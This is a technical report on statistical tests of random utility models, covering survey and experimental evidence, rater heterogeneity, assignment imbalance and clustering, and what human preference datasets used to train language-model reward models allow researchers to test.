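Kitamura and Stoye developed their test for surveys in which many households face each choice set once. Each choice set is a budget, meaning everything a household can afford at one year's prices. These surveys sample different households each year, so the repeated observations of each budget come from different households. The test checks whether a single distribution of preferences could explain the spending in every year.

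An example with two budgets shows how this restricts the data. Suppose a household's purchases in each year would also have been affordable in the other year, with money to spare. Its choice in the second year implies that it prefers that year's goods to the first year's, and its choice in the first year implies the opposite. No household can consistently do both, so if 60% of households buy goods in the first year that they could easily have afforded in the second, at most 40% can do the reverse in the second year. Researchers can check this with survey data, without following any household from one year to the next.

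With more budgets, the test compares the observed shares with mixtures of rational types, in four steps:

1. Find the mixture of types that comes closest to the observed shares. The test statistic is the number of observations multiplied by the squared distance between the two. If a mixture matches the shares exactly, the statistic is zero and random utility passes.
2. Find the closest mixture again, but this time give every type at least a tiny minimum share. Use this mixture as the truth in an artificial population that satisfies random utility.
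3. Draw new samples from the observed data with replacement, a procedure called the bootstrap. Record how far the shares in each new sample differ from the observed shares, and add these differences to the shares in the artificial population.
4. Calculate the statistic for each artificial sample, again with the minimum share. Reject random utility if the real statistic is larger than 95% of the artificial ones.

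The minimum share deals with the problem that makes the ordinary chi-squared test fail. Some inequalities that only just hold in the population will by chance hold comfortably in the sample. If they also held comfortably in the artificial population, the artificial distances would tend to be too small, and the test would reject random utility too often. Requiring a minimum share of every type moves the artificial population inwards, so that inequalities close to equality become equalities in the simulation. The minimum shrinks as the sample grows, but more slowly than the sampling error.

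In simulations with three budgets, the test falsely rejected random utility between 1.6% and 7.2% of the time when the intended rate was 5%. Without the minimum share, it rejected too often. Its power depended on the type of violation. With 100 observations per budget, it detected one violation 93% of the time and another only 20%, but with 1,000 observations per budget it detected the second violation 97% of the time.

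Kitamura and Stoye applied the test to British spending data from 1975 to 1999, using between 715 and 1,509 households per year. They divided the data into overlapping blocks of seven years and sorted spending into three, four or five categories of goods, which gave 57 tests. In 52 of these, the estimated shares did not exactly fit any mixture of rational households. But none of the departures was statistically significant, and the lowest p-value was 0.13.

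Some of these tests had little chance of finding a violation. As households became richer, later budgets often included everything in the earlier ones. When that happened, the choices could not contradict each other in the way described above. With three categories of goods, the years 1993 to 1999 allowed only four patterns of choice, three of them rational, and the data could have violated only one inequality.

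Computing time is another limit. *An alternative approach for nonparametric analysis of random utility models* (Turansick, 2025) tests the same hypothesis by filling in the missing choice sets instead of listing every type.

### A large experiment across people

The British survey covers only the budgets that arose historically. *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018) instead reports an online experiment that included every possible choice set. In it, 2,135 people made 12,297 choices. The experimenters also varied how hard the options were to understand, using three levels.

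Aguiar and colleagues used Kitamura and Stoye's approach and rejected random utility for the data combined across difficulty levels. When they analysed each level separately, they rejected it only for the middle one, which was also the only level where they found that adding an option could make an existing one more popular. Random utility fit the choices at the low and high levels, but only with a different distribution of preferences at each.

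Aguiar and colleagues could not reject a model in which preferences vary between people and each person considers only some of the options. If this model is right, the violations occurred because people overlooked options, and their preferences did not change with the choice set. The paper describes the choices as independent observations, although participants made nearly six each on average. Having many participants doesn't guarantee independence unless each person answers only once.

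### Do repeated choices depend on one another?

Birnbaum objects to tests on individuals because the same preference may persist through a run of questions, which would make the answers dependent. How much this matters depends on the sequence of the questions. Suppose that each block of questions contains every choice set once, and the person keeps one preference order throughout a block but may change it between blocks. The choices within each block fit one order, so the shares for the whole session fit a mixture of orders exactly, and a test can never falsely reject random utility. But if all the repeats of a pair come close together, the person may answer different pairs with different orders, as the adviser did in the badly planned version of her meetings. A test may then falsely reject random utility.

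Dependence can also hide intransitive behaviour. Suppose someone chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a in half of the blocks, and makes the opposite choices in the other half. Every block is intransitive, but the share for each pair is 1/2. These shares satisfy the triangle inequality and are the same as those of someone who tosses a coin for each question, so a test that uses only the shares cannot distinguish the two people. A random utility model fits the shares, but this does not imply that the first person's preferences were transitive at every moment.

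McCausland and colleagues checked for dependence by looking at the order of each person's answers to repeats of the same pair. Someone who changes their mind during the session might choose a three times and then b three times. If the choices are independent, all 20 orderings of three a's and three b's are equally likely, and only two have a single switch, so the probability of a single switch is 10%. The test combines the results from all ten pairs, using exact probabilities.

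If answers were independent, about seven of the 141 participants would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05, and about one or two below 0.01. The actual counts were 12 and five. The most extreme participant switched exactly once on each of the ten pairs, with a p-value of 0.00000007. Most participants showed no sign of a lasting change, but six answers per pair provide little evidence. Repeats of the same pair were also about 30 questions apart on average, so a preference that lasted for ten questions would affect many neighbouring answers to different pairs but would rarely last until the same pair came up again.

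McCausland and colleagues also argue that a rejection of random utility is informative even when independence fails. If someone follows one random utility model early in the session and another later, the choice shares will resemble a mixture of the two, which is also a random utility model. A rejection would still suggest that the choices depended on their context. This argument holds as long as each choice set appears about equally often in both periods, which a random order achieves only approximately.

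Wilcox designed an experiment to test whether one choice affects the next. Each of the 12 repeated pairs contained a riskier and a safer lottery. Each pair appeared once after a question in which most people were expected to take the risk, and once after a question in which most were expected to play safe. People who tend to repeat themselves should take the riskier lottery more often after a risky choice, while people who tend to alternate should take it less often. The average difference between the two occasions was less than one standard error from zero, so Wilcox did not reject independence.

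This is a useful reply to the worry that each answer directly influences the next, but a weaker reply to Birnbaum. When nearly everyone takes the risk on a question, taking it reveals little about a person's current mood, so the test might miss a mood that lasts for several questions. The test also averages over people, so those who repeat themselves could cancel out those who alternate. Wilcox notes that the conclusion applies to this kind of experiment, with simple pairs of lotteries and payment for one randomly selected choice.

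### People who vary their answers on purpose

Random utility models attribute changes in a person's answers to changes in their preferences. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, investigated whether people sometimes change their answers deliberately. They asked 80 students ten questions, each a choice between two lotteries, and repeated each question several times with others in between. Later, they asked seven of the questions three times in a row, after telling the students that they would.

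When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once, compared with 71% when the repeats came in a row. Nearly all of these changes occurred on questions designed to be hard, where neither lottery was clearly better. On some questions, the students could also pay a small fee to have a computer toss a coin for them, and 29% did so at least once. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had varied their answers when the repeats came in a row said they had done it on purpose, usually to hedge or diversify. This is surprising because the experimenters paid for only one randomly selected choice, so the students had no portfolio of winnings to diversify.

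Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the variation was deliberate. They acknowledge that this conclusion assumes preferences stay fixed while someone answers the same question three times in a row. A random utility model would also fit the varying answers if preferences could change even between consecutive questions. Paying for the coin is harder to explain this way if people value lotteries by their expected utility, because a coin toss between two lotteries can never be better than the preferred one.

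Deliberate variation can produce real violations of random utility. Suppose someone judges options on two criteria and wants the lower of the two average scores to be as high as possible. Option x scores 10 and 0, y scores 4 and 4, and z scores 0 and 10. When only x and y are available, this person always chooses y, because choosing x some of the time would lower the average on the second criterion. When z is also available, choosing x half the time and z half the time gives an average of 5 on both criteria, which is better than always choosing y. Adding z therefore raises the probability of choosing x from 0 to 1/2, which violates regularity.

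Someone who wants an even split between two lotteries may alternate between them. Each answer is then predictable from the last, which violates independence even when the choice probabilities satisfy every inequality. McCausland and colleagues check for people who switch too rarely, so their test would miss someone who switches too often.

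## How do differences between raters distort the test?

Preference data usually come from many people, who differ from one another. These differences alone cannot make choices violate random utility, provided every choice set draws its raters from the same population. If different choice sets draw from different populations, consistent raters can fail the test, and even when the population is the same throughout, inconsistent raters can pass it.

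### What disagreement can and cannot do

Suppose each rater has their own distribution over preference orders, and each rater's share of the labels is the same in every choice set. The average of these distributions, weighted by the raters' shares, generates the pooled choices. This average is also a distribution over preference orders, so the pooled choices fit a random utility model however strongly the raters disagree.

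When groups of raters follow different Bradley-Terry models, the average of their choice probabilities generally does not follow a Bradley-Terry model. In the invented example below, two groups each follow the model exactly. They agree about a and b, but the first group ranks c last and the second ranks it first.

| | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (60% of raters) | 90% | 90% | 98.8% |
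| Group 2 (40% of raters) | 90% | 1.2% | 10% |
| Everyone | 90% | 54.5% | 63.3% |

Under Bradley-Terry, the pooled odds of 9 to 1 and about 1.2 to 1 should multiply, so a should beat c 91.5% of the time. The pooled figure is only 63.3%. This also violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires at least 90%, so no independent-noise model fits. The pooled figures are still consistent with random utility, because the sum around the triangle is 0.9 + 0.545 + 0.367, or about 1.8, which is below the limit of 2.

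*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that such mixtures exist by comparing the probabilities of the two possible cycles, which are equal under Bradley-Terry but not necessarily under a mixture. If a different randomly chosen rater labels each pair in the example, the cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a has probability 18%, and the reverse cycle has probability 3%.

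One can read Bradley-Terry as a model of disagreement, in which the randomness comes from picking an annotator. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that this reading assumes the annotators' biases follow a standard logistic distribution for every prompt and pair of responses. The two groups violate this assumption because they disagree far more about c than about a and b.

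A Bradley-Terry model fitted to mixed preferences still produces scores. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), its ranking converges to that of the Borda rule, which orders options by their average share of wins. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, c's average in the example is 41% and b's is 32%, so the model ranks c above b, although most raters choose b over c.

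Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, finds the same pattern in an experiment on snacks. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58%, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 84%. Difficulty in comparing chocolate with fruit could explain the violation, but so could differences in taste. The figures fit a population in which nobody finds any comparison hard and the rankings are distributed as follows: 58% rank the snacks KitKat, M&M's, fruit; 23% fruit, KitKat, M&M's; 16% fruit, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% KitKat, fruit, M&M's. Si compared the two explanations on the snack data and on judgements of image similarity. In both, differences in taste accounted for more of the real data than difficulty did, while ruling out more randomly generated data.

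The averaging argument needs every rater to satisfy random utility, not just a weaker kind of consistency. The doctoral student's colleague satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, yet the colleague's choice probabilities summed to 2.1 around the triangle. Si shows that the sum can reach 2.5, but no more, in a population of raters who all satisfy that condition. With seven or more options, even strong stochastic transitivity does not guarantee random utility. In Si's example, the options are arranged in a row, and the rater nearly always picks the earlier of two options that are at least three places apart, but only slightly favours the earlier of two that are closer. No distribution over orders produces these choice probabilities. A real violation in a pooled test therefore shows that some raters don't fit random utility, but not that any of them has cyclic preferences.

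### When different raters answer different questions

The problem in the badly planned version of the doctoral student's meetings with his adviser can also arise with many raters. Suppose that, in the Condorcet profile, the abc rater sees only a and b, the bca rater only b and c, and the cab rater only c and a. They choose a over b, b over c, and c over a, which forms a cycle. The three choice probabilities again sum to 3, although every rater has a transitive order and always follows it.

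Repetition makes this worse. If each pair receives 20 labels, all 60 labels follow the cycle. Under random utility with independent labels, this has a probability of at most (2/3)^60, or about three in 100 billion, so a test would reject random utility with great confidence. If the researcher assigns raters to pairs at random, all three kinds of rater are equally likely to label each pair, so each probability falls to 2/3 and the sum returns to 2.

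Assignments in practice are rarely this bad, so it helps to know how much damage a smaller imbalance can do. Let Q(t) be the share of raters of type t in the population, Q_ab(t) their share among those who label the pair {a, b}, and p(t) the probability that a rater of type t chooses a over b. The error in the pooled probability is

Σ [Q_ab(t) − Q(t)] p(t), summed over all types t.

Since p(t) lies between 0 and 1, the error is largest when every over-represented type always chooses a and every under-represented type never does. It then equals the total amount by which the over-represented types exceed their population shares. This amount is the total variation distance between the pool and the population. If it is at most δ for each pair, each probability is wrong by at most δ, and random utility implies

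1 − 3δ ≤ P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2 + 3δ.

The spurious excess is therefore at most 3δ, and it can reach that limit. In the three-rater population, suppose the researcher leaves out only the bca raters from the pair {a, b}, the cab raters from {b, c} and the abc raters from {c, a}. Each pool then lacks a third of the population, so δ is 1/3. Everyone who remains chooses a from the first pair, b from the second and c from the third, which completes the cycle and makes the sum 3.

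Under the bound, a sum of 2.4 can be due to assignment alone only if at least one pool differs from the population by at least 13 percentage points. A researcher who has reason to believe that δ is at most 5 points should compare the sum with 2.15 instead of 2. Imbalance in the assignment can also hide a violation by lowering a sum that would otherwise be above 2 to the limit of 2.

The same argument bounds the error in other inequalities by one δ for each choice set involved. Regularity compares two sets, so the spurious excess is at most 2δ. With five options, the Block-Marschak inequality for a pair uses eight sets, so an imbalance of 5 percentage points could push an expression that should be at least zero down to −0.4. More labels do not reduce these errors, but random assignment turns them into ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the number of raters grows.

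Most tests assume, as Si does, that people's preferences are independent of the questions they face. Kitamura and Stoye start from the same assumption but relax it in their application, because a household's total spending may be related to its tastes. They use a control function, a statistical correction for the part of spending that is related to preferences. In a labelling task, letting people skip questions could also link preferences to the questions answered, if those who prefer b to a tend to skip the pair {a, b}.

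Random assignment controls which options people are offered, but not which ones they consider. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) models people who may consider only some of the available options, and lets the set they consider depend on their preferences in any way. If five options are on offer and a person considers at least two, they might choose anything except their least favourite. To explain the choices in data on car insurance, the model requires that more than three quarters of households considered only some of the available deductibles. Pairs are safer because a rater who considers both options has considered the whole set.

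### Inconsistent raters who pass together

Two people can produce the same choice probabilities as the person who switched between two opposite cycles from one block of questions to the next. Suppose one always chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, and the other always makes the opposite choices. If they label equally often, each pooled probability is again 1/2, so the pooled choices satisfy random utility, and collecting more labels will not change that.

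The pooled choice probabilities are consistent with random utility, but this doesn't show that the individual raters have preference orders. In the example, neither rater has one, yet their pooled choices pass the test. Economists often assume individual preference orders as part of the model. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023), for example, describes random utility as a theory of a society in which every individual is rational in the ordinary sense, and only the choice of a randomly selected individual is random.

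The split between the two cycles need not be even. If every rater follows one of the two cycles and a share t follows the first, the sum is 3t, which random utility allows whenever t is between 1/3 and 2/3. Consistent raters can also hide inconsistent ones. If half the raters follow the first cycle and the other half rank the options cba, the sum is 3 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = 2, the largest value random utility allows.

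Inconsistent households could go undetected in the British spending data in the same way. In the example with two budgets, let v be the share of inconsistent households, whose purchases in each year were easily affordable in the other, and w the share whose purchases in each year were unaffordable in the other. The two proportions in the test sum to 1 + v − w, and random utility requires this sum to be at most 1. The data therefore pass whenever v is no greater than w, so as many as half of all households could be inconsistent.

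*Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) shows exactly when a population with no consistent members can pass the test on data that include sets of three or more options. In its main example, half the diners at a restaurant rank chicken first, then steak, then frogs' legs, and the other half rank steak first, then chicken, then frogs' legs. Chicken and steak each get half the orders whenever both are available, and nobody orders frogs' legs. Two other groups of equal size would produce the same sales on every menu. The first orders chicken when the choice is chicken or steak, but switches to steak when frogs' legs are also on the menu. The second does the reverse. Every diner in these two groups makes choices that depend on an option they never order.

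This disguise fails easily. If 51% of diners order chicken from each menu, the two percentages add up to 102%, so at least 2% of diners must have ordered chicken both times, and those diners are consistent.

For three options, the general condition is simple. An inconsistent person who chooses a from {a, b, c} must reject a in at least one of the two pairs that contain it. Such a person can therefore choose a in at most two of the three sets, and a population made up entirely of inconsistent people must satisfy

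P_T(a) + P(a over b) + P(a over c) ≤ 2,

with the same limit for b and c. Caliari and Petri prove that these conditions are also sufficient. When a sum exceeds 2, the excess is the smallest share of consistent people that could have produced the data.

The first table of shares in this report, with 30% of choosers ranking the options abc, gives sums of 1.5 for a, 1.4 for b and 1.1 for c. Its choice probabilities were built from a mixture of orders, but a population in which nobody has an order could produce the same probabilities. Caliari and Petri show that this is always possible, with any number of options, when no order has a share above 25%. With three options, it is impossible if one order has a share above two thirds. Widespread disagreement therefore makes it harder to infer from pooled choices that individuals are rational.

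Caliari and Petri trace the idea to Becker, who argued in 1962 that erratic consumers could produce orderly demand in the aggregate, and to later work by Grandmont. The result shows that pooled data can't rule out inconsistent raters, but it gives no reason to think that real raters are inconsistent. Inconsistent raters would look consistent in pooled data only if their errors offset each other in just the right way, and Caliari and Petri expect the true share of rational people to be well above the minimum.

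Linking each rater's answers removes much of the ambiguity. If the two raters who cycle in opposite directions each label all three pairs, their cycles are visible. A single cycle could still come from a rater whose preference order changes between questions. But if the answers are independent, the probability that such a rater repeats the same cycle five times in a row is only about 0.2%.

### What a single label mixes together

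Suppose raters compare a longer answer with a shorter one on many prompts, and the longer answer wins 60% of the time. Si points out that such a share could mean that everyone chooses the option with probability 0.6, or that 60% of people always choose it and the rest never do. With many prompts, it could also mean that everyone agrees about every pair and the longer answer is better in 60% of them.

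These explanations predict identical data if each pair gets one label and each rater gives one label. Their predictions differ once a pair or a rater appears twice. The table shows how often two labels agree, meaning that both favour the longer answer or both favour the shorter one.

| Source of the variation | Same rater, same pair | Different raters, same pair | Same rater, different pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
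| Every rater picks the longer answer 60% of the time | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 60% of raters always pick the longer answer, and 40% never do | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| Everyone picks the longer answer in the same 60% of pairs | 100% | 100% | 52% |

A dataset with one label per pair can still record which rater gave each label, which provides the last column. This record is enough to detect a rater who always favours longer answers, but it cannot distinguish raters who choose at random from raters who agree about everything, because both produce 52%. The researcher needs a second label on the same pair to tell them apart.

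If we have repeat labels from the same rater and from different raters, we can split the variance of a label into three parts. Let s be the agreement rate when the same rater labels a pair twice, d the rate when two different raters label it, and c the rate expected by chance from the overall 60/40 split, which is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A rater who chooses the longer answer with probability p gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one answer, so raters' own inconsistency contributes (1 − s)/2. By the same reasoning, disagreement between raters contributes (s − d)/2, and differences between pairs contribute (d − c)/2. The three parts add up to 0.24, the variance of a single label.

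Suppose s is 85%, d is 70% and the total is 0.24. Inconsistency then accounts for 0.075 of the total, disagreement for 0.075 and differences between pairs for 0.09. Collecting only one label per pair would have revealed only the total.

The calculation assumes that raters answer each repeated question independently of their earlier answers. If a rater remembers an earlier answer and repeats it, s rises, and inconsistency within raters looks like disagreement between them. Si's test remains valid whether raters answer independently, always copy their first answer, or do something in between, because it concerns only the population's choice probabilities. However, copied answers can't show how consistent a rater is.

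Other people's labels cannot replace repeated choices by the same person unless the researcher assumes that people resemble one another. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) gives each user a separate utility for each model and task and assumes no connection between users. In that setting, information about the individual choice probabilities comes from repeated comparisons within the same context.

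Even exact pairwise probabilities for a population would not show which preferences its members hold. If half the raters rank three responses in the order abc and half in the order cba, the probability is 1/2 for every pair, as it is when equal shares of raters hold each of the six possible orders. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences alone do not identify the distribution of annotator types, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. A ranking helps because it links several comparisons by the same rater. Asking one rater about each of the three pairs separately does this too, and it also allows cyclic answers, which a ranking cannot express.

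All of this depends on knowing who gave each label. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) simulates two annotators with strong but opposite preferences. In this simulation, the pooled probability is close to 1/2 over large regions, and a reward model that assumes a single annotator fails to capture either person's preferences. The paper calls this kind of mismatch an open problem, especially when the data do not identify the annotators.

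### Many labels from few raters

Raters' lasting differences also affect the margin of error. A thousand labels from ten people contain less information about the population than a thousand labels from a thousand people, because each person's labels tend to resemble one another. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which this resemblance multiplies the variance of an average. If each rater gives m labels, and any two labels by the same rater have correlation ρ, then

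design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The formula comes from the variance of a rater's total, which is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance. If the labels were independent, the covariances would be zero, so dividing by the sum of the m variances gives 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 100 labels from each of ten raters and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 1,000 labels are worth about 92 independent ones. For a share near 50%, the standard error rises from 1.6 percentage points to 5.2. Extra labels from the same raters hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 100 independent labels.

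A correlation of 0.1 is easy to overlook. In the example of longer and shorter answers, it raises how often a rater's labels on two different pairs agree from the 52% expected by chance to about 57%.

Uneven workloads increase the loss. The formula then uses the sum of the squared workloads divided by the total number of labels instead of m. If one rater gives 500 of the 1,000 labels and ten others give 50 each, this figure is 275, the design effect is 28.4, and the labels are equivalent to only about 35 independent ones.

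Reward models are usually fitted as if there were no such loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method, which chooses the scores that maximise the average log-likelihood over all the labels. This treats every label as an independent draw, so margins of error calculated from it will be too small when a few raters supply most of the data.

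Ignoring clustering can cause false rejections even when assignment is random. Suppose a, b and c are three styles of answer, and the population's tastes follow the Condorcet profile. Each rater has a fixed order of styles and applies it to every prompt. Ten randomly chosen raters each label 100 prompts comparing a with b, ten others compare b with c, and another ten compare c with a, also on 100 prompts each. The true sum is 2, so random utility holds.

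Each rater gives the same answer 100 times, so the 3,000 labels contain only 30 independent observations, and the standard error of the sum is 0.26. A test that treats the labels as independent computes a standard error of about 0.026 and rejects random utility when the sum exceeds about 2.04. This happens whenever at least 21 of the 30 raters choose in the direction of the cycle. The test therefore rejects 43% of the time, when it should reject no more than 5% of the time.

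The remedy is to treat the rater as the unit of observation. Si's test does this by averaging each person's answers to a question before combining the averages across people, and basing the margin of error on the number of people.

How the labels are spread across pairs also matters. If each of the 30 raters labels all three comparisons equally often, every rater's sum is exactly 2, and so is the pooled sum. The other three orders each give a sum of 1, so with this design, raters who keep to an order cannot push the pooled sum above 2, even by chance.

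## What do annotation pipelines record, and what can be tested in them?

Developers collect preference labels to train language models, and training requires neither repetition nor overlap. Liu and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of responses from many chatbots. The prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. The answer in one response is Jacob Zuma. The annotator prefers the other, in which the answer is Cyril Ramaphosa and there is advice to check recent sources.

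Developers then build a reward model by taking a trained language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score. The rest of the network converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers (4,096 for LLaMA 7B). If the score is a weighted sum of these numbers, fitting the Bradley-Terry model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' lists. Finally, developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

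The reward model can learn from pairs that have no options in common because it computes every score with the same weights. Such pairs can't be used to test random utility, which allows someone to prefer the cautious answer about South Africa and the confident answer about everything else.

### One judgement per prompt

In the simplest design, each prompt has its own two responses and one person labels them. The choice sets don't overlap and each has only one label, so a random utility model fits the data whatever the labels are. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed the share of annotators who preferred each response, but one of its four datasets had a single label for most comparisons, so only the small part with at least two labels was usable. Repeated labels from the same person are even rarer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that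 annotators seldom judge the same output twice in the more widely used datasets.

Some developers ask a rater to rank several responses and then split the ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs and 84 triples, and none of the triples can be cyclic because the pairs all come from one ranking. A thousand such rankings would give 84,000 triples without one inconsistency, but would not show whether the raters would have been consistent if they had judged the pairs separately. Having many people rank the same nine responses doesn't make random utility testable either, because the shares of the different rankings are themselves a distribution over orders, so random utility fits perfectly.

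Pairs that developers derive from scores have the same limitation. If one person scores four responses to a prompt, the scores put the responses in order, with possible ties, and so do scores averaged over several people. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the HelpSteer2 dataset originally provided only mean scores from five annotators, but a later update added the individual annotations.

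In another common format, the rater chooses the best of several responses. Developers can turn this choice into pairs by recording that the winner beat each of the others, but the resulting pairs can be misleading. In the first table of shares, a wins 40% of choices from {a, b, c} and b wins 30%, so a beats b in 57% of the derived pairs that contain both, but a wins only 50% of choices when a and b are the only options. The Bradley-Terry model will always fit the pairs derived from one choice set perfectly, whatever the raters chose, because the derived odds are ratios of the options' shares, and such ratios multiply exactly as the model requires.

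### Public votes between models

On public leaderboards such as LMSYS, visitors write prompts and vote between two models' responses. If an analyst treats the models as the options, the votes include repeated comparisons of the same pairs, and the pairs form triangles, so the analyst can test the triangle inequality.

At the level of models, random utility means that a voter, a prompt and a response from each model are drawn at random, and the voter's ranking of the responses puts the models in order. The distribution of these orders must be the same whichever two models are compared. This holds if the site picks the two models at random after the voter has written the prompt, and if the mix of voters and prompts stays stable. But leaderboards add and retire models, and if a was compared with b mostly in the spring, when visitors asked about programming, and b with c mostly in the autumn,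 when they asked for stories, the assignment problem from the previous section returns. Comparing only votes from the same period would reduce this problem. If votes are anonymous, the analyst also can't tell how many came from the same few people, so the margin of error is uncertain.

### Several raters for each item

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required three to five independent annotators for each sample, which consists of a prompt and two responses. Annotators had to meet a higher standard for subjects such as programming than for general prompts, so the population of annotators differs between subjects. The labels can show how often people disagree about a pair, but they cannot refute random utility because the pairs don't share responses.

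The dataset also leaves out samples on which even the three most similar annotations differed by more than two points. This makes sense for training, since strong disagreement may mean that annotators missed something, but discarding disagreement pushes the remaining choice shares away from 1/2. Suppose three raters label each pair in the Condorcet profile, and the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, a stricter rule than HelpSteer3-Preference uses. The favoured option in each pair wins unanimously with probability 8/27 and loses unanimously with probability 1/27, so it wins 8/9 of the pairs that remain. Over many such triples, the three probabilities would sum to 2.67 instead of 2, and an analyst would reject random utility even though it is true.

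*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries. At least ten annotators judged each of more than 2,582 sets of responses. Individual annotators took part in many conversations, and different annotators judged some of the same prompts, which helps researchers separate differences between people from differences between prompts. With ten labels, the standard error of a share near 50% is about 16 percentage points. The main obstacle to testing random utility, however, is that each prompt has its own responses.

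The same paper reports a survey with much more repetition. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, and each saw a random 20 of 60 prompts and chose one of four responses to each. That gives about 5,000 choices per prompt, enough to estimate a share near 50% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Because prompts were assigned at random, the respondents to each prompt came from the same population. Yet these data could not have contradicted random utility either. Everyone who saw a prompt chose from the same four responses, so the shares can't be compared with shares from a set of only two or three of them.

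The choice of responses also affects what can be tested. Zhang and colleagues found that when they sampled four responses from a language model in the usual way, 60–80% of the time none reflected traditional values, or none reflected what they call survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. If two responses are nearly the same, many raters will split about evenly between them. The triangle inequality is violated only if the probabilities around a cycle average more than 2/3, so a dataset of similar responses is unlikely to contain a violation.

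An older dataset of jokes has both repetition and overlap. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) describes these data, which Simpson and colleagues published in 2019. The dataset has 4,030 jokes and 28,210 pairs. Each joke appears in 14 different pairs, and five people judged each pair. If the pairs were random, we would expect about 370 triangles. An analyst could use two labels per pair to guess the direction of a cycle in each triangle, and the other three to test whether the probabilities in that direction sum to more than 2 on average. However, raters could also answer that neither joke was funnier, and Chawla and colleagues drop those answers. This is a problem for a test of random utility because the people with a definite opinion may differ from one pair to the next.

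The table compares these designs.

| Data | Labels per choice set | Raters | Shared options | Possible test of random utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses, one label | 1 | One per pair | None | None |
| Ranking split into pairs | 1 | One per ranking | Within each ranking | None, since cycles cannot occur |
| Public votes between models | Up to thousands | Visitors to the site | Models recur | Triangle inequality, if voters and prompts are comparable |
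| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3–5 | Stricter entry for specialist subjects | None | None |
| Community Alignment | At least 10 for 2,582 sets | Many conversations each | None | None |
| Survey by Zhang and colleagues | About 5,000 | Random 20 of 60 prompts each | None | None |
| Jokes | 5 | Five per pair | Each joke is in 14 pairs | Triangle inequality, averaged over triangles |

### Majority labels and display order

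Even when several people label the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. A pair that splits 51 to 49 then looks the same as a unanimous one. With many raters, majority labels can show whether weak stochastic transitivity holds, but random utility does not imply it.

If there are only a few raters, treating majority labels as individual choices can produce false rejections of random utility, because the majority favours the more popular option more often than a single rater does. The table shows the effect on the Condorcet profile, for which random utility holds and the sum should be 2.

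| Raters per pair | Probability that the majority picks the favoured option | Sum around the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 74.1% | 2.22 |
| 5 | 79.0% | 2.37 |
| 7 | 82.7% | 2.48 |

Display order can hide violations of random utility. Some raters tend to choose the first response, especially if they have no preference. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) observes that preference datasets rarely let people declare indifference, so raters with no preference usually still have to pick a response. If the order is random, a rater who always picks the first response chooses each option half the time. A rater who tosses a coin has the same choice probabilities, and random utility fits them.

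Partial position bias pulls every probability towards 1/2. If raters pick the first response a share β of the time and otherwise follow their preferences, a sum of s around the triangle becomes 1.5β + (1 − β)s. A real violation with a sum of 2.4 falls below the limit of 2 when β is above 44%. Even a population that always follows the same cycle, with a sum of 3, passes the test when β is above 2/3.

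Without randomisation, the error can go the other way. Suppose a always appears before b, b before c, and c before a. Raters who pick the first response every time would then complete the cycle without having any preferences. Randomising the order and recording it for each label solves both problems, since the analyst can then estimate the choice probabilities separately for each order.

### Do the labels measure preferences?

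So far, we have assumed that a label reflects a preference, even if the preference changes from moment to moment. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't reflect a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research, including Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related.

Some people judged the same or similar material more than once in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rate the harmfulness of prompts. Both datasets use scales of about 100 points, and a person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the 683 comparisons from PRISM and 36% of the 673 from PluriHarms. In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and response were identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

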